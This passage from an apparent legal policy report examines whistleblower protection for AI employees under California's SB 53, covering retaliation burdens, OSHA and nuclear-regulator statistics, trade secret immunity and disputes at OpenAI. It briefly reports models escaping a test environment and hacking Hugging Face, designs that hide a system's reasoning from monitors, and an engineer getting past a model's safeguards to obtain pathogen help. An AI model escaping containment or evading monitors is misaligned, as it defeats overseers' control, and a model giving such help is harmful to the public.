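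The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee chose when to report. If Joan wrote to the Attorney General because she expected to lose her job, the report and the dismissal would fall close together even at a company that never retaliates. A court therefore cannot tell whether the company retaliated just from the gap between her report on 2 April and her dismissal on 20 May. The improvement plan of 17 March is better evidence, because it shows that the company was considering dismissal before she reported.

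### Why older problems help the employer

If Joan proves her part of the case, section 1107.1(g) of the Labor Code shifts the burden to the company, which must prove that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons independent of the report. LawAI points out that section 1102.6 shifts the burden in the same way for employees who report breaches of SB 53 under California's older whistleblower statute.

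The California Supreme Court interpreted section 1102.6 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a case that resembles Joan's. Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint in hardware stores. He often missed his sales targets, and in spring 2017 the company put him on an improvement plan. Around the same time, he said, his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back from the retailer. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. It later dismissed Lawson for failing to meet the goals of his plan.

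A federal trial judge ruled for PPG under a test from discrimination law, which requires the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Employees dismissed for performance that really was poor can seldom prove this. The California Supreme Court held that section 1102.6 sets a different test. An employee can win even if the stated reason is true, as long as his report also contributed to the dismissal and the employer cannot show that it would have dismissed him for poor performance alone. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated. But the case shows that an employee at risk of dismissal for poor results can make a report that his employer acts on.

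The worry about shielding has a basis in this rule. Clear and convincing evidence means the company has to show that its claim is highly probable, whereas Joan only has to show that hers is more likely true than not. Suppose the jurors think there is a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Courts do not put a number on the standard, but 65% would probably fall short of it, and the company would lose a case in which it was probably telling the truth. A legislature may accept some such errors because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own reasons. Still, a weak employee whose manager kept poor notes is safer from dismissal after filing a report than before.

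Joan's company can show that its review predates her report, that the plan set goals and an end date, and that it acted when that date arrived. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a discrimination case, the US Supreme Court held that going ahead with a step the employer was already contemplating is not evidence of retaliation. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that advises employers, tells companies to "carefully document their adverse employment decisions". Such records help most when managers made them before anybody reported anything. If Joan's manager wrote a critical memo on 10 April, it would carry much less weight, and backdating it to 10 March could ruin the company's case.

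Closer supervision after a report creates a harder problem. Suppose Joan's manager had never checked her code before 2 April, but then read every line and found serious mistakes. He might never have found them without the report. The company would have to show that it would have found them anyway, or that it checks everyone on an improvement plan the same way.

### The Carr factors

Courts have had longer to work out the same-action defence for federal employees. Since *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999), judges have weighed the strength of the agency's evidence for its action, the strength of the involved officials' motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers. SB 53 does not mention these factors, but a California judge would probably find them useful, since the company's burden is the same.

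The evidence against Joan is fairly strong, at least if the company dismisses people for late and faulty evaluations. Her manager's motive depends on what she reported. If he had approved the May release and would have received a bonus for it, a court should look harder at his reasons than if he worked in another division and had no stake in the launch.

How the company treated Joan's colleagues could decide the case. If it put ten other engineers on improvement plans that year and dismissed the seven who missed their goals, Joan's dismissal would look routine. If it extended the plans of all seven and dismissed only Joan, the March review would not be an adequate defense, because a poor rating alone evidently did not lead to dismissal. Small AI safety teams may have too few similar employees to compare, and a developer that has never dismissed a tester for late work has no precedent to cite.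 A company can reduce this problem by applying the same written performance rules to all its engineering teams.

An employee who performs poorly can benefit from reporting a danger even if she would lose at trial. Her employer may hesitate to dismiss her, or may pay her to leave quietly. She has to weigh these benefits against legal costs, harm to her reputation and, under some laws, the risk of paying part of the employer's legal fees if her complaint is frivolous.

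### What became of complaints to OSHA

SB 53 is too new to have results, so the best guide to how such cases end is federal data. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under 25 statutes, including those on aviation, nuclear power and corporate fraud. The table shows its determinations for fiscal years, which begin in October. The columns for 2018 to 2023 are totals of its annual figures.

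| Outcome | All statutes, 2023 | All statutes, 2018–2023 | Aviation (AIR21), 2018–2023 | Nuclear (ERA), 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 23 (0.6%) | 203 (1%) | 13 (3%) | 2 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settlement | 868 (24%) | 4,570 (24%) | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissal | 2,154 (59%) | 10,808 (57%) | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) | 466 (58%) |
| Withdrawal | 562 (15%) | 3,097 (16%) | 60 (12%) | 17 (11%) | 83 (10%) |
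| Employee went to court instead | 42 (1%) | 325 (2%) | 0 | 6 (4%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 19,003 | 484 | 159 | 803 |

About three-quarters of the 2023 cases arose under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employees to show that they would have kept their jobs if they had not made the report. That is harder than showing that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The aviation, nuclear and Sarbanes-Oxley statutes are closer to SB 53, because they use the contributing-factor test and require the employer to meet its burden with clear and convincing evidence. Even with this easier test for employees, OSHA dismissed more than half of the complaints under each of these statutes.

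Investigators may have sided with more employees than the few merit findings suggest. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009), a review by Congress's auditing agency, reports that OSHA tries to settle every complaint it considers valid before sending it to government lawyers. In fiscal year 2007, OSHA sent those lawyers only 12 complaints. They litigated none of them, and all 12 ended in dismissal.

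A settlement does not prove retaliation either, because an employer may pay to avoid the cost of a dispute. Settlement payments in 2007 averaged $5,288 under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which might well be less than the cost of fighting the claim, and $133,575 under Sarbanes-Oxley. Only two settlements of nuclear whistleblower claims that year included money, one of $8,000 and one of about $132,000. An AI engineer with a high salary and unvested shares could expect a settlement closer to the Sarbanes-Oxley average, or well above it, so weak claims could be more tempting in AI than in most workplaces.

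In May 2026, OSHA's data page still had no outcomes for years after 2023. OSHA's budget request for 2027 lists 14,125 complaints received, 3,352 docketed for investigation and 3,245 investigations completed in fiscal year 2025, but not the results.

### Why OSHA dismisses complaints

OSHA's statistics have no category for bad faith, so the 2,154 dismissed complaints are not a count of employees who complained in bad faith. The statistics also concern retaliation, not whether the original report was true.

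Some employees miss the deadline for complaining, which is 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, 90 under the aviation statute and 180 under the nuclear one. Others work for an employer that the statute does not cover, or complain to the wrong agency. Such mistakes about jurisdiction are not evidence of whether an employee is honest. OSHA has revised its online form to send people to the right agency automatically, and expects about 3% fewer complaints in 2026 as a result.

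OSHA's regional offices also applied different standards when screening complaints, officials told GAO. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, investigators could screen out a complaint without entering it in the national database if it was late, outside OSHA's jurisdiction or did not allege the basic elements of retaliation. In 2007 one region screened out 222 complaints and investigated 163, while another screened out 2 and investigated 73. The same complaint could therefore have been recorded as a dismissal in one region and left out of the national statistics in another.

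GAO found that when OSHA did investigate a complaint, it often dismissed it because the available evidence did not show a violation. The amount of evidence available depended partly on the investigator. Officials thought one person could manage 5 to 12 open cases, but the average in October 2008 was 16, and in one region it was 35. Between a third and a half of the investigators who answered a survey had received no specific training on Sarbanes-Oxley or the aviation statute, and 13% lacked a laptop they needed. In 2010 GAO concluded that OSHA had done little to make sure investigators had the training and equipment they needed.

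The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General later checked 75 investigations, all but one from the region that includes California, against eight essential elements of OSHA's manual (*Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely*, 2020). In 72 cases, investigators or their supervisors fell short on at least one element. Forty cases had errors in identifying and contacting witnesses, and 54 had errors in supervisory review. Investigators missed the legal deadline in 88% of cases, by an average of 634 days.

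These figures do not describe OSHA as a whole. An earlier audit of three other regions, published in 2015, found only 18% of investigations incomplete. In the later audit, a former investigator who had accused the region of failing complainants chose 15 of the 75 cases. Some of the errors were minor. The auditors could not tell how many decisions complete investigations would have changed, because nobody knows what the uninterviewed witnesses would have said. They found no evidence that investigators had favoured employers or been pressured to close cases.

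The same audit shows that counting unconfirmed allegations can be a poor way to judge a complaint. The auditors found some merit in only one of the former investigator's 77 allegations. They rejected 50 and could not confirm the other 26, mostly for lack of information or records. Yet they also confirmed that the region's investigations were incomplete and late, which was close to the investigator's main complaint.

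Staffing has not kept up since. One table in OSHA's budget request shows its whistleblower programme falling from the equivalent of 145 full-time staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025, although another table gives 141 for 2025. The agency still cut the average age of its pending investigations from 187 days to 151 in 2025, partly by assigning special teams to its oldest cases.

### What happens on appeal

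Some employees whose complaints OSHA dismissed later won or settled on appeal, but their chances in 2007 depended on who heard the case. OSHA's own appeals committee reviewed 69 dismissals and upheld 68. In the remaining case, the employee withdrew while a regional office was reinvestigating. Administrative law judges, who work for the Labor Department but outside OSHA, closed 207 appeals under other statutes, and the employee won or settled in 71 of them, about a third. This does not imply that OSHA was wrong a third of the time, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and employers can appeal too.

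Research on Sarbanes-Oxley points to problems in how officials applied the law. Moberly's 2007 study, *Unfulfilled Expectations*, examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the first three years of the act's whistleblower protections. Employees won 13 of 361 cases (3.6%) at OSHA and 6.5% of their appeals to administrative law judges, according to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*. The department's review board had never ruled for an employee, and it overturned three of the judges' six decisions in employees' favour. These rates are lower than GAO's largely because GAO counted settlements as favourable outcomes.

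Many employees in the study lost because officials read the act's boundaries strictly, before anyone considered why the employer had dismissed them. When OSHA did consider causation, employers won almost 90% of the time. According to Compliance Week, Moberly took this to mean that OSHA had not properly applied the burden of proof. Most of those employers may instead have had independent reasons for the dismissals, and the win rate alone cannot rule that out.

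The success rate stayed low. By June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). Employers' lawyers told the Center that the complaints were weak, while employees' advocates blamed the department. A complaint can be weak because the employee made it up, but also because he has no documents, picked the wrong statute or misunderstood the manager's reasons.

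### Federal employees and the mass dismissals

U.S. federal employees take retaliation complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects the civil service. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* gives 4,017 new complaints for 2024 and 6,572 for 2025, a rise of 64%. These totals cover every "prohibited personnel practice", a category that includes nepotism and discrimination as well as retaliation against whistleblowers. The report does not give the number of complaints that concerned whistleblowing.

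In early 2025 the government dismissed thousands of probationary employees, who are recent hires or people new to their posts. The report does not attribute the surge in complaints to these dismissals, and complaints were already rising quickly, by 36% in 2023 and 30% in 2024. If they had grown at either rate again, the office would have received between 5,200 and 5,450 in 2025. That leaves somewhat more than 1,100 complaints that the earlier trend does not explain. The mass dismissals could easily account for them, but we can't confirm that from annual totals. Monthly figures or a count of complaints from probationary staff would help.

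The office obtained favourable outcomes in 318 cases in 2024 and 295 in 2025, while the number of complaints it closed rose from 3,768 to 6,210. Favourable outcomes therefore fell from about 8% to 5% of closed complaints. This share is a poor measure of honesty, because federal employees are unlikely to have become much less truthful within a year.

A change in the office's legal position is a simpler explanation for part of the fall. In February 2025, under the previous Special Counsel, the office sided with six dismissed workers and won them a temporary reprieve. It later determined that the mass dismissals were not prohibited personnel practices, and opposed the employees' petition to the board that hears such cases. The same complaint, filed that spring, could therefore have gone from promising to hopeless within a few months.

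### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to measure how often real employees report a danger because they expect to lose their jobs. The Hamburg experiment measured false reports by students assigned to be unproductive. Neither OSHA nor the Office of Special Counsel publishes the performance history of the people who complain to it.

The federal office counts disclosures of wrongdoing separately from complaints about personnel practices. If many employees used these disclosures to protect themselves from dismissal, the number would probably have grown noticeably faster when jobs became insecure in 2025. It rose by 44% that year, after rising by 42% the year before. This is only weak evidence against the practice being widespread, because many probationary employees had no warning that would have let them file first, others may have kept quiet out of fear, and a disclosure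 offers little protection against a dismissal that has nothing to do with the individual.

For each employee, a proper study would need the dates when a manager first recorded a performance problem, when the employee first raised the danger with anyone, and when the employer decided on dismissal. It would also need an independent judgement of whether the danger was real. Researchers could then compare reports from employees who had already received a poor review with reports from their colleagues. If the first group's reports proved true much less often, the critics would have evidence that the threat of dismissal attracts bad reports.

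The date of the first warning would be the hardest to establish. Suppose Joan had told her manager about the model at a February meeting and nobody took notes. The company's records would show only a poor review followed by a report, as if she had made the report to protect her job. But the February conversation would already have been a disclosure to a person with authority over her, and the review of 3 March might have been the first act of retaliation.

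## Disclosing trade secrets in a safety report

To show the Attorney General that the model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, Joan has to describe in her letter how she tested it, what it answered and how she got around its safeguards. Her employer would call much of that a trade secret, and could sue her for disclosing it even if it never fired her.

Legally, a trade secret is information that gains value from not being generally known and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret (Levine and Seaman, 2017, *The DTSA at One*). Unlike a patent, it doesn't have to be registered, so nobody decides in advance whether a particular test result qualifies. Companies also use nondisclosure agreements, which can forbid staff to reveal confidential information even if it is not a trade secret.

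| Information in a safety report | What a rival could gain | What an official needs |
|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | Knowledge of the model's strengths and weak points | The results, and enough about the method to judge them |
| Training methods and model design | A cheaper route to the same performance | The features that create the danger |
| Details of a dangerous capability | Little, though a criminal could gain a lot | A description of what the model can do, and seldom the working instructions |
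| Model weights | The model itself | Supervised access to the model, without a copy |

Joan can make her case with test results alone, but an engineer who thinks a new model design will hide a system's reasoning from its monitors cannot explain the danger without describing the design.

If a whistleblower tells a regulator in confidence, the information remains a trade secret. If she tells a newspaper, it may permanently stop being one, because anyone can then read it. If she tells a rival, she gives the rival its commercial value. Copying files to a personal drive doesn't disclose them, but a thief might find them there.

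### The federal immunity, clause by clause

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. It also includes an immunity for whistleblowers, now 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b).

The immunity applies to any individual and removes criminal and civil liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law". Wallerstein and Stabile report in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* that courts have applied it to state-law claims too. The provision does not mention contracts, so an employer can still argue that the employee broke a nondisclosure agreement.

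The individual must disclose the secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) calls this a "cone of silence", because officials must by law protect trade secrets and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality. Joan's letter meets this requirement, but a message to a journalist, a rival or an independent safety researcher does not.

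The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The employee need not prove the violation, since it only has to be "suspected". But an employer could argue that "solely" denies immunity to an employee who reports a real danger partly to save her job, even though SB 53 protects her. A judge might instead read "solely" as a limit on how she uses the secret, so that she would lose immunity for selling it but not for wanting to keep her job.

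The immunity also covers anyone who puts a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, meaning that the public cannot read it. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts about confidential information, or refer there to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee whose contract does neither. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18*, "employee" here includes contractors and consultants, and the section does not excuse obtaining material by unauthorized means. Joan may describe the logs of her own tests, but the immunity would not excuse guessing a colleague's password to read his.

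### Dangers that break no law

The immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover the warnings that AI employees most want to give. If Joan's company complies with SB 53 and its own safety plan allows the May release, her letter may warn of a catastrophic risk without reporting a violation.

SB 53 closes part of this gap. According to FindLaw's text, a developer may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, so Joan's nondisclosure agreement cannot bar her from sending her letter, even if the danger breaks no law. But SB 53 grants no immunity from trade secret claims, and a state legislature cannot repeal a federal claim. Joan would have to argue either that suing her over the letter is retaliation, or that the company has no misappropriation claim because the law lifted her duty to keep the secret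 from the Attorney General. Both arguments seem reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on either.

Older law would give her some help. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of court-made rules that judges often follow, recognizes a likely privilege to disclose trade secrets relevant to public health or safety. Criminal charges would be improbable, because the main federal offence requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the secret's owner. But without the immunity, a lawyer could tell her only that writing to the state is probably safe, not that it is definitely safe.

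The pending federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect Joan "even if the whistleblower can't point to any law violation", according to LawAI, because it counts a failure to respond appropriately to a danger as an "AI violation". But the bill introduces its definitions with the words "In this Act", so such a failure does not clearly count as a violation of law for the purposes of the trade secret immunity. The operative clause of the House version, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, protects "any lawful act" of providing information. An employer could argue that Joan's letter was not lawful because it misappropriated a trade secret.

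AIWI and CARMA (2026), two organisations that study AI whistleblowing and AI risk, want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They object that the phrase is undefined and may require the employee to prove both the danger and the company's poor response to it. Evidence of a poor response is often in management emails that a tester never sees, so the wording could also tempt her to look for confidential documents. Deleting it would make her report easier to write but would not settle whether she is liable for disclosing trade secrets. Congress could settle that with one sentence extending section 1833(b) to confidential reports that the AI bill protects.

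A lawsuit may shrink the gap first. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident that July, when its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair business practices. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its safeguards. If the courts accept Bonta's theory, many AI dangers will also be suspected violations of law, so both the federal immunity and California's older whistleblower statute will cover more reports. Even before a ruling, an employee can point to the complaint to show that her suspicion is not far-fetched.

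### Employees who take documents

The immunity is for disclosing trade secrets, but employees often copy files first. The law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) described a situation that employers fear, in which a departing employee downloads company files, refuses to return them, and has his lawyer claim immunity because he disclosed them solely to report a suspected violation. The firm asked whether the immunity would cover acquiring the files as well as disclosing them. Judges have mostly answered such questions under other whistleblower and employment laws, and their tests differ.

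In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a company sued a former employee for breaking his confidentiality agreement by keeping company documents to support a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A federal judge in Virginia rejected his defence, holding that the act is not a "license to steal documents and break contracts". Under this approach, the outcome depends on the agreement, and the usefulness of the documents makes little difference.

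The New Jersey Supreme Court was more flexible in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, believed that the company had promoted a man over her because of her sex. She copied more than 1,800 pages, many of them from personnel files that she could see in her job, and gave them to her lawyers. The company dismissed her for it, and the court restored a jury verdict in her favour. It told judges to weigh:

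- how the employee came by the document, since handling it at work is better than rummaging for it;
- what she did with it, since showing a lawyer is better than passing it round the office;
- how strong the employer's interest in secrecy is;
- whether she broke a clear policy that the company regularly enforced;
- whether the document's relevance outweighs the disruption to the business;
- why she copied it when she could have described it;
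- how the ruling would affect the purposes of the anti-discrimination law and the rights of both sides.

An employee who passes this test can still be prosecuted. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015) the same court let criminal charges proceed against a school board employee who had taken confidential records for her lawsuit.

*Erhart v. BofI* (2017) is closer to an AI safety case, because the documents went to regulators. Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, reported suspected wrongdoing to federal agencies and kept copies of bank records, some of which he sent to his mother. The bank sued him. He said every document he took related to something he had reported. A federal judge declined to reject his defence before trial and asked whether taking the documents was reasonable given what he was reporting. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

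Boeing dismissed two auditors who had given information to a Seattle newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court considered only whether the whistleblower statute, Sarbanes-Oxley, named the recipient. It held that the statute protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, and rejected the argument that the auditors were protected because a news story might eventually bring the information to one of those recipients.

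Suppose Joan copied 40 pages of logs from her own tests and sent them to the Attorney General. She would do well under *Erhart* and *Quinlan*, but badly under *JDS Uniphase* unless SB 53 overrode her contract. It probably would for the letter, but perhaps not for the copies she kept at home. If she had downloaded the weights as proof, she would probably lose under all of these tests, because the file would be very valuable to a rival, a thief could run it, and an official could test the model on the company's own computers instead. SB 53 has no clear rule about copying. Adding one would help cautious employees and employers who want their files back.

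### How often defendants invoke the immunity

Crowell & Moring's *How 5-Year-Old Defend Trade Secrets Act Has Met Its Goals* (2021) reports around 1,400 federal trade secret cases a year since 2017. By 2019, 72% of them, or roughly 1,000 that year, included a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Levine and Seaman (2019) analysed nearly 500 cases from the act's first year, focusing on how companies used the new right to sue. There appears to be no published count of cases in which a defendant invoked the act's whistleblower immunity.

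Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* compared the two decisions that had been issued after almost two years of litigation.

In *Unum v. Loftus*, an employee of an insurance company left with two boxes of papers, a packed briefcase, a shopping bag full of records and a laptop, according to Miller Nash's *A new court decision reveals pitfalls that may prevent whistleblower immunity*. The company sued, and he asked the court to dismiss the suit, claiming whistleblower immunity. The court refused because a judge considers only the plaintiff's allegations at that stage, and the company had not alleged that he was a whistleblower. Foley & Lardner think he might have done better by first filing an answer with his own account.

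In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a dismissed manager sued her former employer for discrimination, and the company countered that she had given its trade secrets to her lawyer. She had done so under a court order, and the judge found her immune. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes this as the first such ruling.

There were only two rulings on the immunity in its early years, compared with more than a thousand suits, which suggests that few defendants invoked it, successfully or not. These counts do not show how many employers decided not to sue because of the immunity, or how many cases settled after a defendant raised it. Neither ruling resembles a case in which an employee poses as a whistleblower to take secrets to a competitor.

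### Exit agreements and alleged leaks at OpenAI

The best-known AI dispute over secrecy was about contracts. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise never to disparage OpenAI, which could stop former staff from criticizing the company even with public information. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the provision on equity and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

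In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on a whistleblower complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to impede reports to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make these disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action. An agreement like the one alleged would block confidential reports to officials, which carry the least risk to trade secrets.

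OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive material. He believes the company's real grievance was a memo he had sent to board members about its weak protection against theft. OpenAI says that raising security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputes his description of its security. The federal bill protects reports of security lapses, so it would probably cover a memo like his. It would not obviously cover sending the safety document to outsiders.

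OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, reported that they were accused of sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* is a longer account, first published by the Wall Street Journal.

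The researchers had argued inside OpenAI against new model designs that would make systems more capable but harder to monitor. Balesni discussed a proposal on this with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorized him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, he also shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt. On 1 September a news site published claims about the design of OpenAI's newest model. The company investigated, told Balesni that it suspected Greenblatt of the leak, and asked to see the researchers' phones, some of which had disappearing messages turned on. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

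Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI cited the disappearing messages when it fired them. Wang says the company fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and that she opened it by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside and say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI said the use of an unapproved messaging app was not the only reason, and that it had no problem with Wang's access in itself. In a public statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cites a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denies that the firings were about safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* adds that the company says it tolerates "good-faith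 mistakes".

Critics of broad whistleblower laws can't cite this case as a leak excused as whistleblowing, because the researchers deny that they leaked. Supporters can't cite it as proven retaliation either, because, as thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes, OpenAI's first statement was compatible with anything from a pretext to a breach that left it no choice. If the researchers sued under SB 53, their discussions with managers would help them more than any conversation with Greenblatt, who is not a permitted recipient. They would still have to show that they had reported a specific catastrophic danger, and a proposal for an industry-wide promise might be too general.

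They then published an open letter asking OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A written rule would help both sides, since the *Quinlan* test also depends partly on whether the employee broke a clear policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in late October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

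### Whether rivals could hire their way to secrets

AI companies already accuse one another of getting secrets from new hires. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI after eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, two of them allegedly taking source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first amended complaint in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI itself did, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*. Under California law, merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation.

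By June xAI's case rested on the claim that one engineer had revealed training techniques in a recruiting presentation. Lin dismissed it for good, holding that a company that passively receives a secret has not "acquired" it, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. Apple sued OpenAI in July, alleging among other things that a former engineer kept an Apple laptop and used a software flaw to download files. In October OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files to Apple (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). These are allegations, and none of them appears to involve whistleblower law.

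LawAI's warning about hired insiders concerns a law that protects every disclosure. Even such a law might only stop the old employer from punishing the insider. The new employer would still be liable for using the secrets, unless the legislature removed that liability too. But Lin's ruling makes the warning more serious, because if the insider were immune and the new employer had only listened, the company that lost its secrets might have nobody to sue.

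A law that protects only confidential reports to named recipients does not protect disclosures to a competitor. An engineer who gives her new employer the old one's training methods has no defence under section 1833(b), SB 53 or *Tides*. Sending the same material to the Attorney General as cover would not excuse her disclosure to the new employer.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to narrow who may report if every report must go to someone bound to secrecy, because a sales manager's report then endangers secrets no more than a safety researcher's. San Francisco Public Press links the late cut in SB 53's coverage partly to companies' wish to protect trade secrets. More reports would still put more sensitive files in government hands, where hackers could steal them or an official could leak them. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so competitors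 cannot use that law to get them. The exemption does not protect the reports from hackers, so a state that widened coverage would need to store them securely.

### Details that are dangerous to publish

Some information is dangerous regardless of its commercial value. If Joan gave a newspaper the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, along with the model's answers about the pathogen, readers could repeat her test on the released model, and a few might follow the instructions. Trade secret law does little to prevent this, because it protects information based on its commercial value and would let a company publish the same prompts itself.

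Biologists have faced a similar choice. In December 2011 an American biosecurity board asked two journals to publish the conclusions, but not the methods, of experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind the following March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full. Scientists can report a finding without its methods, but experts may disagree about whether the methods are dangerous.

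Joan could separate them in her letter too. She could name the model, describe the kind of help it gave and how long the safeguards held, and identify the folder that contains the transcripts. An official could then demand the folder and show it to a biologist. But a short description is easier to dismiss as speculation, and if the company deletes the folder before anyone asks for it, Joan will have no evidence beyond her own account.

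## How often safety regulators confirm the reports they receive

California has not yet published anything about how its officials handle letters like Joan's, so the best evidence comes from agencies that have taken warnings from insiders for decades. These agencies close most reports without confirming them. This doesn't prove that most reports are worthless, because each agency defines "substantiated" differently and many of the unconfirmed reports were never investigated.

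### What the nuclear regulator does with a report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses America's commercial reactors and thousands of other users of radioactive material, calls the reports it receives allegations. Its *Backgrounder on Allegations* defines an allegation as an as-yet unverified assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in a regulated activity. Hawkins (2025), one of the agency's allegation coordinators, describes this as a low threshold, because the report need not describe even a potential violation. For example, a mechanic who says that his supervisors discourage questions has made an allegation.

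Every nuclear plant has its own system for logging and fixing faults. Reports of faults already in that system are common, and under NRC guidance, staff should not treat them as allegations unless the worker can explain why the plant will not handle the fault properly.

An allegation then goes through four steps.

1. Any NRC employee who receives it must pass it promptly to an allegation coordinator. The coordinator checks with the worker that the agency has understood the problem, and the NRC normally sends an acknowledgement letter within 30 days.
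2. A review board of NRC staff and managers decides what to do, generally without using the worker's name. It can order an inspection or investigation, pass the matter to another agency, ask the plant to look into it, or take no action. If the danger is urgent, the NRC tells the plant to investigate and fix it immediately.
3. Staff evaluate each concern. The agency aims to finish within six months, except for complex cases and those involving retaliation or deliberate wrongdoing.
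4. The agency tells the worker what it concluded.

The board's option of asking the plant for information has long been controversial. In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to the plant and wanted the NRC to refer as few as possible. The NRC's current directive, *Management of Allegations* (2024), still tells staff to request information from the plant whenever possible and appropriate.

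The NRC has good reasons to ask the plant about a concern, since the plant has the maintenance records and can repair a fault the same day. But the plant's managers may also prefer to find nothing wrong, so if the NRC closes a concern after hearing mainly from them, that is weaker evidence of a false alarm than a clean inspection would be. The NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* do not separate these two cases. They count allegations received, open and substantiated, among other things, but do not show how the agency checked them.

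### How many nuclear allegations prove true

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, most containing one to three concerns, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Over those five years, it confirmed an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about "materials licensees", which include nuclear fuel factories, medical users of radioactive material and sellers of products such as glowing gunsights.

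The report does not explain why the second figure is twice the first. One likely reason is that some concerns are easier to check than others. In recent years many of the concerns about materials came from consumers who had noticed radioactive products for sale online. An official can settle such a complaint by looking at the advertisement and checking whether the seller has a licence.

The three largest categories of reactor concerns were deliberate wrongdoing, retaliation, and workplaces where people were afraid to speak up. Smaller categories, including engineering, maintenance, fire protection and cybersecurity, together made up about a fifth of the total. The 22% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often nuclear engineers are right when they warn of a physical hazard.

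The NRC's monthly tables give more recent figures for operating reactors. The totals below sum the figures for each plant in the May 2026 editions of *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* and *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*.

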